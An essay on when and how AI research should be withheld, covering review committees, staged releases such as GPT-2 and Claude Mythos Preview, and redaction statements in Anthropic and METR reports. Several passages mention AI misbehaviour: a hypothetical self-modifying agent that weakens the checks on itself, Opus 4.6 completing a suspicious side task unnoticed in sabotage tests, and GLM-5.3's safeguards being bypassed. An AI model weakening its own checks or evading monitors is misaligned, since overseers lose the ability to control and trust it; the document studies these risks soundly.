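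Anyone can appeal by arguing that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough or that the date for reconsideration has passed. A new committee then reviews the decision, and at least half its members must have had no part in making it. The paper also names the committee members, so critics know whom to challenge and members have a reason to be careful.

The form would need changes before the invented lab could use it. Its first question is about misuse, but the lab mainly worries that a rival with lawful aims will build a stronger system too soon. The committee should therefore also ask who could use the details, how much sooner they could build the system, and what they might do with it.

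The procedure also protects against excessive secrecy better than against careless publication, because outsiders can appeal a decision to withhold, but an appeal against publication would come too late. An incomplete form could even lead to the release of a dangerous method because the committee ran out of time. The lab could avoid this by withholding disputed details for a short, fixed period while the committee finishes its work.

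Navaie presents the code as a proposal, not a proven remedy. The paper's small trial used a scheme to score eight published papers and did not test the committee. Navaie expects a lab that adopts the code on its own to bear costs that its competitors avoid, and suggests that conferences, funders and regulators require the code. Without financial help, such requirements could exclude researchers who can't afford the extra work.

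Independent advice also has limited power if nobody has to follow it. The US biosecurity board recommended redacting research, then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether the authors would have complied. Partnership on AI suggested that the AI field explore a similar body, but noted that other countries would need their own. Researchers might welcome one, since in the 2019 survey they trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations more than any technology company to shape AI in the public interest.

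### When safety is a cover for secrecy

The reports about DeepMind support the objection that lab review mostly protects profits. But a commercial motive doesn't always make the decision wrong, because an embargo slows rivals just as much whatever the reason for it. The motive matters more when commercial and public interests conflict. For example, a company might suppress evidence that its model is unsafe but announce a large saving in training costs to impress investors, even though the announcement helps rivals more than the safety evidence would.

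Navaie's outside reviewer and public log would make it harder for a lab to pass off protecting a trade secret as a safety measure. A lab withholding code only to protect its lead would have to make up a threat to put on the form and get an outsider to sign it. As another safeguard, Partnership on AI suggests that authors disclose their funding in more detail and report any changes their company made to the paper. It acknowledges that someone still has to work out how to enforce this.

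These safeguards work less well if a lab suppresses the whole paper. A conference can demand a log entry only for work submitted to it, and an outside reviewer can't object to a decision that the lab never mentions. Both checks would probably miss the unflattering results that DeepMind reportedly held back. Requiring labs to log the studies they begin could help, as could letting staff report suppressed safety findings to a regulator.

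Companies can also admit that some omissions are for commercial reasons. The invented lab could label those as commercial secrets and ask its committee to approve only the omissions made for safety. Readers could then judge the two kinds separately, and the committee would not have to endorse a business decision.

### Authors without an institution

Independent researchers can start with Partnership on AI's questions for assessing their own work. For one question, they imagine regretting publication a year later and explain what went wrong, then do the same for a decision not to publish. They also consider who might misuse the research, what resources those people would need, and how soon another group would make the discovery. Their answers will still reflect their blind spots, so they should show the answers to someone else.

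That could be as simple as asking two people to act as a small version of Navaie's committee. One should understand the technical work and the other the possible harm, and neither should gain from publication. The author can first describe the general kind of result, then share the details only if both agree to keep them confidential. This won't stop another group from publishing, but it gives an optimistic author a chance to hear an objection before publishing.

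An author who fears losing credit may publish too soon. Partnership on AI suggests posting a *cryptographic hash* of the paper, a short code calculated from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the code, and changing even one comma changes the code. If the author later releases the file, anyone can calculate its hash and confirm that the paper existed when the code first appeared. A journal or another trusted party could instead keep a dated copy.

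The author could also share the paper only with people who ask and explain why they need it. But it may be hard for one person to check who those people are, and a promise not to pass the paper on may be hard to enforce. If the method would be dangerous if misused, the author may do better to keep the paper private and post only its hash until a suitable organization can review it.

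## Releasing the rest in stages

An author who withholds part of a design can still publish it later. In a staged release, the author publishes in steps and uses the results of each step to decide whether to take the next. OpenAI made the first large attempt at this in AI with GPT-2.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them from smallest to largest over nine months. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights.

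| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of all four models |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four |
| August | 774 million | A first report on misuse and benefits |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and code for detecting GPT-2's text |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. Larger models tend to write more coherent text, so the company wanted to study the smaller ones before deciding whether to release the rest. It also hoped to give researchers time to build defenses and the public time to become more suspicious of what it read.

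Between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. It saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that they were building anything, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussion. It acknowledged that it could not easily observe skilled groups, such as those working for governments.

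Four outside organizations also studied the models under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable three or four of every 20 news stories GPT-2 generated and showed them to people. People found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, close to the rate for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, moving from the second-largest model to the largest made less difference than the previous increase in size, which suggested that the final release would add relatively little risk.

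Other results were less comforting. A group at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it quickly learned the nuances of each ideology. A simple detector was right 88% of the time on the smallest model's text but only 74% of the time on the largest model's, where guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI then built a detector that was right about 95% of the time on the largest model's text. But detectors trained on the small models' text did worse on text from the large models, so defenders could not rely on a detector built during an early stage.

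OpenAI could have learned most of this without the public releases, because its own staff and the Cornell team tested the largest model before the public could download it. The public releases mainly showed how people used the smaller models, including for harmless tasks such as completing lines of code and correcting grammar.

Some critics called the delay a publicity stunt. Others called it futile, and they had a good argument, since two students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 in August. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also rebuilt the model and meant to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for a study of GPT-2 and two later experiments, and concluded that staged release depends on coordination. AI researchers expected one another to release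 their software promptly, so anyone who disagreed with OpenAI's schedule could end it by publishing a copy.

By November OpenAI had largely accepted this. It wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because it had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, and motivated people could rebuild the rest. OpenAI had published most of the design at the start, then released the model in stages.

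The charge that OpenAI delayed the release for publicity is harder to judge. The announcement attracted attention, but OpenAI used the delay to run real tests and published results that did not all favor release. The lack of visible misuse does not settle whether the delay was worthwhile, because the delay may have prevented misuse or the danger may never have been serious.

### Claude Mythos Preview

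Later developers more often widened access to a model in stages than released progressively larger versions. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through an online service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days later, and the company could no longer control who used the model.

Anthropic kept much tighter control of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 the company gave access to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that these partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

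Fixing the flaws took longer. Anthropic had also used the model to scan open-source software, often written by volunteers. It estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without the details. Anthropic had already addressed part of this objection, explaining that most maintainers were still early in their 90 days and that describing unpatched flaws would endanger users.

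On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, the company released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class that passes queries on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. The safeguards may have been nearly ready on June 2, or the company may have accepted weaker ones than it first intended. If Anthropic had announced in April what standard the safeguards had to meet, outsiders could have checked which explanation was right.

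Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company first had such models in February and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Defenders got a head start of about five months from the April announcement. It ended when the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

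Z.ai had delayed its own release for safety reasons. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese lab had publicly done so before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). But the weights came with weak safeguards. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of attempts.

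In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and the first appeared after about three months. By early October, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is weak evidence against the idea that disaster follows as soon as a head start ends, because attackers rarely say what tools they used.

The original arrangement has continued with newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organizations can use, and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic also had to make Mythos 5 unavailable at one point, and it restored access for some US organizations only after the government approved.

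In November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. The company had found these classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause has no end date. Anthropic also delayed its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and may wait longer if Amodei is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

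As with GPT-2, it is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the measures but thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than one country's lead would allow.

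### Staging a design

Anthropic released Fable 5 without disclosing its size, architecture, training data or methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It therefore released a model in stages while keeping the design secret, which is easier than publishing the design itself in stages.

A developer can release a small, weak model first, but anyone who understands how the invented lab's agent chooses its edits can try the same method on a model of any size. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5, but a paper can't be withdrawn from rivals who have already read it. A company that runs a model online can also see what people ask it, and Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor safety. Researchers who publish a method rarely find out who is building from it until those people announce their results.

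The author can still choose how much detail to publish at each stage. The natural order is the result, then the principle behind it, then the settings and code, because each stage brings a rival closer to a working system.

The first step can still do harm. News of what GPT-3 could do sped up its strongest competitors more than any code did. So the people who need to prepare should hear about the result before the public does, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. For a self-modifying agent, those people would be evaluators and regulators.

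### What a stage can teach

An author learns nothing by waiting between steps without a stated question, a way to observe the answer, and a rule for how the answer will affect the next step. OpenAI asked whether people would misuse the smaller models and monitored public forums to find out. It said that misuse would affect the timing of later releases but didn't say how much misuse would stop them.

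The forums could answer only part of OpenAI's question. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there was a 10% chance that someone was seriously misusing GPT-2 and that OpenAI's monitoring would have caught one such case in five. If the monitoring gives no false alarms and finds nothing, then

*remaining chance of misuse = (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%*

Finding no misuse is reassuring only if the author would probably have seen any that occurred. Months of watching would have lowered the estimate from 10% to 8%, while monitoring that caught nine cases in ten would have lowered it to about 1%.

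It is even harder to observe whether a rival is using a published idea. A design's author should instead ask whether evaluators can detect an agent that weakens the checks on itself, how long a coding agent takes to rebuild the method from the parts already public, and whether anyone else has published the method. The author can answer these questions without knowing a rival's secrets.

A stage also has to last long enough for research on the system's social effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that there is no standard period, and that substantial research of this kind usually takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

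### Dates, safeguards and rediscovery

A date is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check when deciding whether the next part is due for release. Disclosure deadlines push software vendors to fix flaws quickly, but a published AI design has no vendor to do this. With a fixed release date, the material also comes out even if the evaluators are not ready. A date works better as a deadline for a public decision, when the author must either release the next part or explain the delay and set a new date.

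A trigger based on safeguards addresses the danger directly, as in Anthropic's November pause. But the company decides whether its filters are good enough, and it earns money once it says they are. A company that wanted to keep a secret could also keep claiming that its safeguards weren't ready. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose early testers, partly so that testers wouldn't fear losing access if they reported bad results. A similar board could decide whether a company has met the trigger.

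Researchers who publish a partial design can't install safeguards in a rival's system, so the condition for releasing the rest has to be something they can confirm from outside, such as evaluators having a reliable test or a regulator requiring labs to run it.

The third option is to release a detail once someone else has published it. Withholding it then no longer delays anyone much, and releasing it lets outsiders check the author's work. But this rule does not respond to a rival that finds the method and keeps it secret, which is the rival the author most needs to know about. It could also release too much. If several labs promise to publish everything as soon as one of them publishes anything, a single careless paper could oblige them all to release all their code. The author should therefore release only the details that are already public.

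These triggers work best in combination. The decision to release can depend on safeguards, a set date can keep that decision from being repeatedly postponed, and rediscovery can prompt an immediate review.

### A schedule for the invented lab

On the earlier figures, the rival needs 12 months to find the method on its own, or 10 if it knows the method works. It needs 5 months from an outline, 2 if it also has the agent's program and settings, and 1 if it has every detail, including the edits the agent made. The lab gives the evaluators the outline in confidence at the start, and they need 4 months to write a test.

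| Stage | Earliest month | What the lab publishes | Question for this stage | Trigger for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The saving, the baseline and the test score | Can evaluators detect an agent that weakens the checks on itself? | A working test |
| 2 | 4 | The outline, savings at several model sizes and the evaluators' test | Do small copies built by outsiders weaken their checks? | They don't, or the lab has a tested fix |
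| 3 | 8 | The agent's program and settings | Can outsiders repeat the full result? | None |

If a trigger is two months late, the lab publishes its reasons and sets a new date.

Suppose everything runs on time and the rival has to start again when the outline appears in month 4. It finishes in month 9 (4 + 5). The program, released in month 8, doesn't help it finish sooner, because rebuilding from the program would take until month 10 (8 + 2). The lab has sped the rival up by 3 months (12 − 9), compared with 7 if it had published the outline immediately. The evaluators' test is ready five months before the rival's system instead of one month before.

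The rival's early work would probably save it some time. If it completed 40% of the job in the first four months, the remaining 60% would take 3 months with the outline (0.6 × 5), so it would finish in month 7, still three months behind the evaluators.

Now suppose another company publishes the full method, including the code and the edits, in month 4, perhaps because the lab's announcement made it hurry to claim credit. The rival then needs only one more month to build a working system, which it has in month 5. If the evaluators are on time, they have one month to use their test before then, but if they are two months late, the rival's system is running before the test exists. Either way, nobody has had time to build small copies and see whether the copies weaken their checks, which was the purpose of the second stage.

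Following the original schedule would now make matters worse. If the test were late, the lab would still be withholding its outline and anything it had learned about the agent's safety, while everyone else worked from a paper that might not mention the problem. The lab should therefore have an emergency release ready before stage 1, with its safety findings and whatever the evaluators have finished, and publish it the day the other paper appears.

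The lab should also read that paper closely before releasing its own program. If the other company published only an outline, withholding the program would still delay the rival by three months. But if the company published working code, withholding the program would mostly slow down people trying to check the lab's claims.

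## Telling readers what is withheld and why

The hypothetical lab plans to withhold its agent's program for eight months, and during that time readers have to judge the lab's claims without the program. A *redaction statement* is a public note in which an author lists what is missing, explains why, and identifies the conclusions that depend on the missing material. Without this note, readers can't tell which claims they can check and which they have to take on trust.

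### What the statement should contain

Navaie's proposed code for AI safety research, the source of the committee procedure described earlier, also scores transparency. Authors can earn full marks by releasing enough code, data and test material for others to examine the work properly. If they can't, they can publish a plan that lists what is withheld, gives the reasons, describes the safeguards and how someone could get access, and sets a condition for reconsidering the decision. Navaie also sorts releases into four levels, shown here with examples from the invented lab.

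| Level | What the author releases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, evaluation methods and overall results | Savings at several model sizes |
| L1, public with redactions | The same kinds of material without the sensitive parts, and a logged reason | The outline of the method without the agent's edits |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders on agreed terms | The agent's program, for the university group |
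| L3, delayed release | The reason now and the material later | The agent's program, for everyone else |

Navaie wants to separate the evidence for a claim from the means of building the system. Drug companies do this when they publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they make the drug. The agent's program is harder to separate because the checker needs it as well as the builder, so it appears twice in the table.

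When METR reviews another organization's redactions, it considers their scope, whether it agrees with the stated justification, whether they strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they are material. METR considers a redaction material if the hidden text bears on a point where METR disagrees with the report.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, sets a legal minimum for explaining redactions. It requires large developers to publish certain safety documents but allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and must keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't apply to ordinary research papers, and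 it covers only developers that train very large models, so the invented lab would probably be exempt.

Together, the three sources suggest five things to tell readers.

| Element | Navaie's code | METR's criteria | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items withheld | Explicit list | Scope | Character of the redaction |
| Reason for each | Justification | Justification and balance | Justification on a permitted ground |
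| Conclusions that depend on them | Not in the four-part plan | Materiality | Not required |
| Route to access | Required | Not a criterion | Not required, but the developer must keep the text |
| Date or condition for review | Required | Not a criterion | Not required |

Readers probably most need to know how the missing material affects the conclusions, and only METR's criteria cover this. A company could black out fifty pages about its office security without weakening its claims about a model, but one missing number could be the entire basis for a claim.

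### Five redactions and some unmarked omissions

In early 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic explained that it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit." Because Anthropic itself decides whether the public benefit justifies disclosure, it gave METR the full text.

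METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic had labeled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted those labels, although one of the four passages was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic labeled the fifth as protecting public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought disclosing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

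These small corrections make the report easier to trust. But METR had also received information that was never in the report, so no redaction showed readers that it was missing. METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in the other experiments.

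A report can depend heavily on unpublished evidence even when nobody has asked a reviewer about any redactions, as happened with the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the section relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic summarized but did not publish. The Risk Report's table of contents also lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]." Readers shouldn't have to guess its subject from its place between entries on protection levels and the security of model weights.

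Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had the same difficulty with the company's next Risk Report, published in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he found it moderately reassuring that Anthropic had volunteered so many of its own mistakes, assuming it was not silently omitting the worst ones. Readers can't test that assumption from the report. A redaction statement should therefore cover any evidence the author relied on and left out, even if it never appeared in a draft.

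A notice of what is withheld can be short. When someone asked about METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed three redactions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states in one sentence that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

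### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR could not write such a sentence about its study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the study at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined records of training compute, headcount, AI use and test scores, including scores for unreleased models, which METR did not try itself. METR took no payment, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

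METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results, and it is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding without this limit, as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

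Readers can examine one important part of the evidence, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to tests less than others do.

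A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the index can't settle the matter. METR's confidence also came from evidence that readers can't see, because Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The missing bottleneck analysis is particularly awkward. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of the study's central conclusions is that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A government deciding how much time it has would care about this conclusion more than almost any other, but it can't check the analysis behind it.

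METR also estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher considered hiring the biggest factor in the speedup. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

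METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports but does not endorse Anthropic's explanation that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

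Relying on METR's judgment means trusting its interpretation of the evidence as well as its honesty. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same access might have arrived at 1.5. When evidence is this ambiguous, having a second expert review it is more useful than getting further assurances from the first.

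METR handled the redactions well in other respects. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR reached any conclusion. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review that member's work. METR also warned that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies, which is a reason for readers to take its mild complaints seriously.

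The contrast with METR's earlier reviews probably comes more from the subject than from a change in Anthropic's attitude. In October 2025, METR found the redactions in Anthropic's first sabotage report justified on balance and accurately marked. A company can discuss whether its model might commit sabotage without explaining how it trains models. But the best evidence of how fast its research is moving includes the discoveries themselves, which rivals want.

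### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day as the assessment, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public about this acceleration in its August Risk Report. Anthropic released the report on August 14, with information up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

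The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

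The public wording was true of the central estimate but much easier to misread than the private wording. Suppose the true figure follows a bell curve centered on the estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 (a number made up for illustration). If the estimate is 1.97, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic had reason to think 1.97 was too high, but if it lowered the estimate to 1.85, the chance would still be 31%. A reader who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean about 1.5 would put the chance at only 5%.

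This suggests a test for any sentence that summarizes withheld material. The author can show the sentence to someone who hasn't seen the private version, ask what they now believe about the question, and then show them the rest. If their answer would change substantially, the sentence was misleading, even if every word was accurate. Omitted material can change the answer without contradicting the public statement, as it did here by showing how close the estimate was to the line.

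It mattered because the line was close to a decision. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra went further and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold by then.

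A defender of Anthropic could fairly reply that a company shouldn't have to publish every uncertain internal estimate, and that Anthropic honestly believed the figure was below 2. But secrecy didn't require this wording. "About 2, and possibly more" would not have shown rivals how to reach that figure. Anthropic could also have redacted the 1.97 from METR's review in November, and evidently chose not to, but that review came 12 weeks after the August report. Brinsa argues that when models help build their successors, such a delay uses up the time outsiders have to act.

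Leaving out data points can mislead in the same way. Someone who plotted only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. According to Mowshowitz, adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A company that publishes such a chart should say whether it has left out unreleased models and which way they would move the line.

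SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A literally true statement can therefore still break the law if it is materially misleading. A rounded figure that happens to mislead would not always break the law, though, and a developer could argue that a cautious reading of an uncertain estimate was reasonable.

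### Mixed motives

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing both competition and the safety implications of large models. It said it planned to give further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

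This was franker than citing safety alone, and it gave readers a rough list and a promise of access. But OpenAI applied both reasons to the whole list, so nobody could tell whether it was withholding the model's size, for example, for safety or for competition. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time. The report would have been more informative with that remark in it.

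Navaie later scored the GPT-4 report and another paper on testing models for harmful behavior, and they averaged 0 out of 2 for transparency. That seems a little harsh for the GPT-4 report, since OpenAI did name what it had left out. But OpenAI set no date or condition for reconsidering those omissions, and its plan for access committed it to very little.

Giving a separate reason for each withheld item is useful because the reasons stop applying under different conditions. If a lab withholds a training method to prevent misuse, it should reconsider when good safeguards exist. If it withholds the method to keep its lead, it should reconsider once competitors have something equivalent, regardless of safeguards. If its statement mixes the two reasons, the lab can keep withholding the method by citing whichever one still applies.

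Sometimes a company's safety and commercial reasons for withholding information can't be separated. Anthropic's explanation for the redactions in November, "could accelerate other AI developers," could refer to the public danger of a race, a loss of business, or both. McCandlish cited both commercial sensitivity and the chance that competitors would learn to speed up their own work. When both reasons apply, the author should give both and say which would be enough by itself. Readers can also check whether the company is consistent. If Anthropic had given investors the estimates of algorithmic progress that it removed from METR's study, its concern about helping rivals would have looked selective. In the passages of its November presentation that Willison transcribed, it described its savings in computing only with an illustration.

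Anthropic faced a harder version of this problem with Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz compares the improvement over Opus 4.6 to several ordinary releases at once. A jump that large might mean that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. Anthropic said in April 2026 that the gains it could identify came from human research. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the researchers who had made the advances, but it could not substantiate this evidence publicly without revealing their discoveries.

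The claim may well be right. METR later judged that factors other than AI were important in late 2025, which is consistent with the claim because Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February. But in April the public had to rely on the company's account of what its own employees had told it, and one answer to the question would have brought the company much more scrutiny.

An author who withholds evidence should state both how sure they are after seeing everything and how sure an outsider should be after seeing only what is public. For Mythos, to use invented numbers, Anthropic might have been 90% sure that people were responsible while accepting that the published evidence justified perhaps 60%. The gap shows how much the author is asking readers to take on trust, and so how useful an outside check would be.

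### Two statements for the invented lab

In month 4, the invented lab publishes the outline of its method, the savings at several model sizes and the evaluators' test. It still holds the agent's program and settings, the edits the agent made and the weights of a model it trained. A weak redaction statement might read:

> We have omitted some implementation details for safety and competitive reasons. These omissions do not affect our conclusions.

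The second sentence is worse. Without the agent's program, a university group would need six more months to check the lab's results, so the omission does affect what anyone can conclude for now. The lab probably means that its own staff would reach the same conclusions either way, which is true but doesn't help readers.

A sound statement would go through the items one at a time.

| Withheld | Main reason | Conclusions that depend on it | Who can see it | When the lab will review it |
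|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's program and settings | Safety: they would let others run a working self-modifying agent sooner | The full saving on large models; how the agent treated the checks on itself | Evaluators and the university group, in confidence | Month 8, or at once if someone publishes working code |
| The agent's edits | Commercial: they would save a competitor work | None of the safety claims; part of the explanation for the saving | Evaluators, on request | Month 9, or when others publish similar edits |
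| Weights of a trained model | Safety: people who can't train a model could misuse it | The reported test scores | The university group, in confidence | Month 8, after a separate review of misuse |

The lab would add a short paragraph explaining that readers can use the outline to look for the saving on small models, but have to trust the lab about large ones until the university group reports. The lab should also mention relevant evidence it never planned to publish, such as abandoned runs, and explain whether that evidence would make its results look better or worse.

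A precise explanation of what is withheld and why can reveal sensitive information. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. The invented lab has this problem when giving its reasons, because it expects the program to save a rival three months, and publishing that figure would reveal how it rates the rival's progress. It can give the figure to its review committee and write only "sooner" in public. If even an item's name would reveal too much, the lab can describe its function, for example "a measurement we used to decide which edits to keep," and ask an outside reviewer to confirm that the description is fair.

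The lab should also let readers check later that it has not changed the withheld material. Navaie suggests publishing cryptographic hashes of important files, short codes that can also establish who made a discovery first. If the lab posts the hash of its full report in month 4 and releases the report in month 8, anyone can confirm that the two match. If the hidden part is a single number, however, a rival can find it by trying every plausible value until the hash matches. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping the string secret until it releases the file.

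## Letting selected outsiders see or check what is withheld

An author who has explained what is missing still has to give readers a reason to believe the claims that depend on it. One way is *controlled access*, giving withheld material to selected people under agreed terms. The invented lab has promised this to a university group and some evaluators. The best-known attempt in biology failed, largely because the US government asked scientists to withhold their methods before it had any system for sharing them.

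### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

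That December the US government's biosecurity advisory board asked both teams to publish their general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not require this. The government said it would find a way to give the details to people who needed them, and *Science* said its response would depend heavily on that plan.

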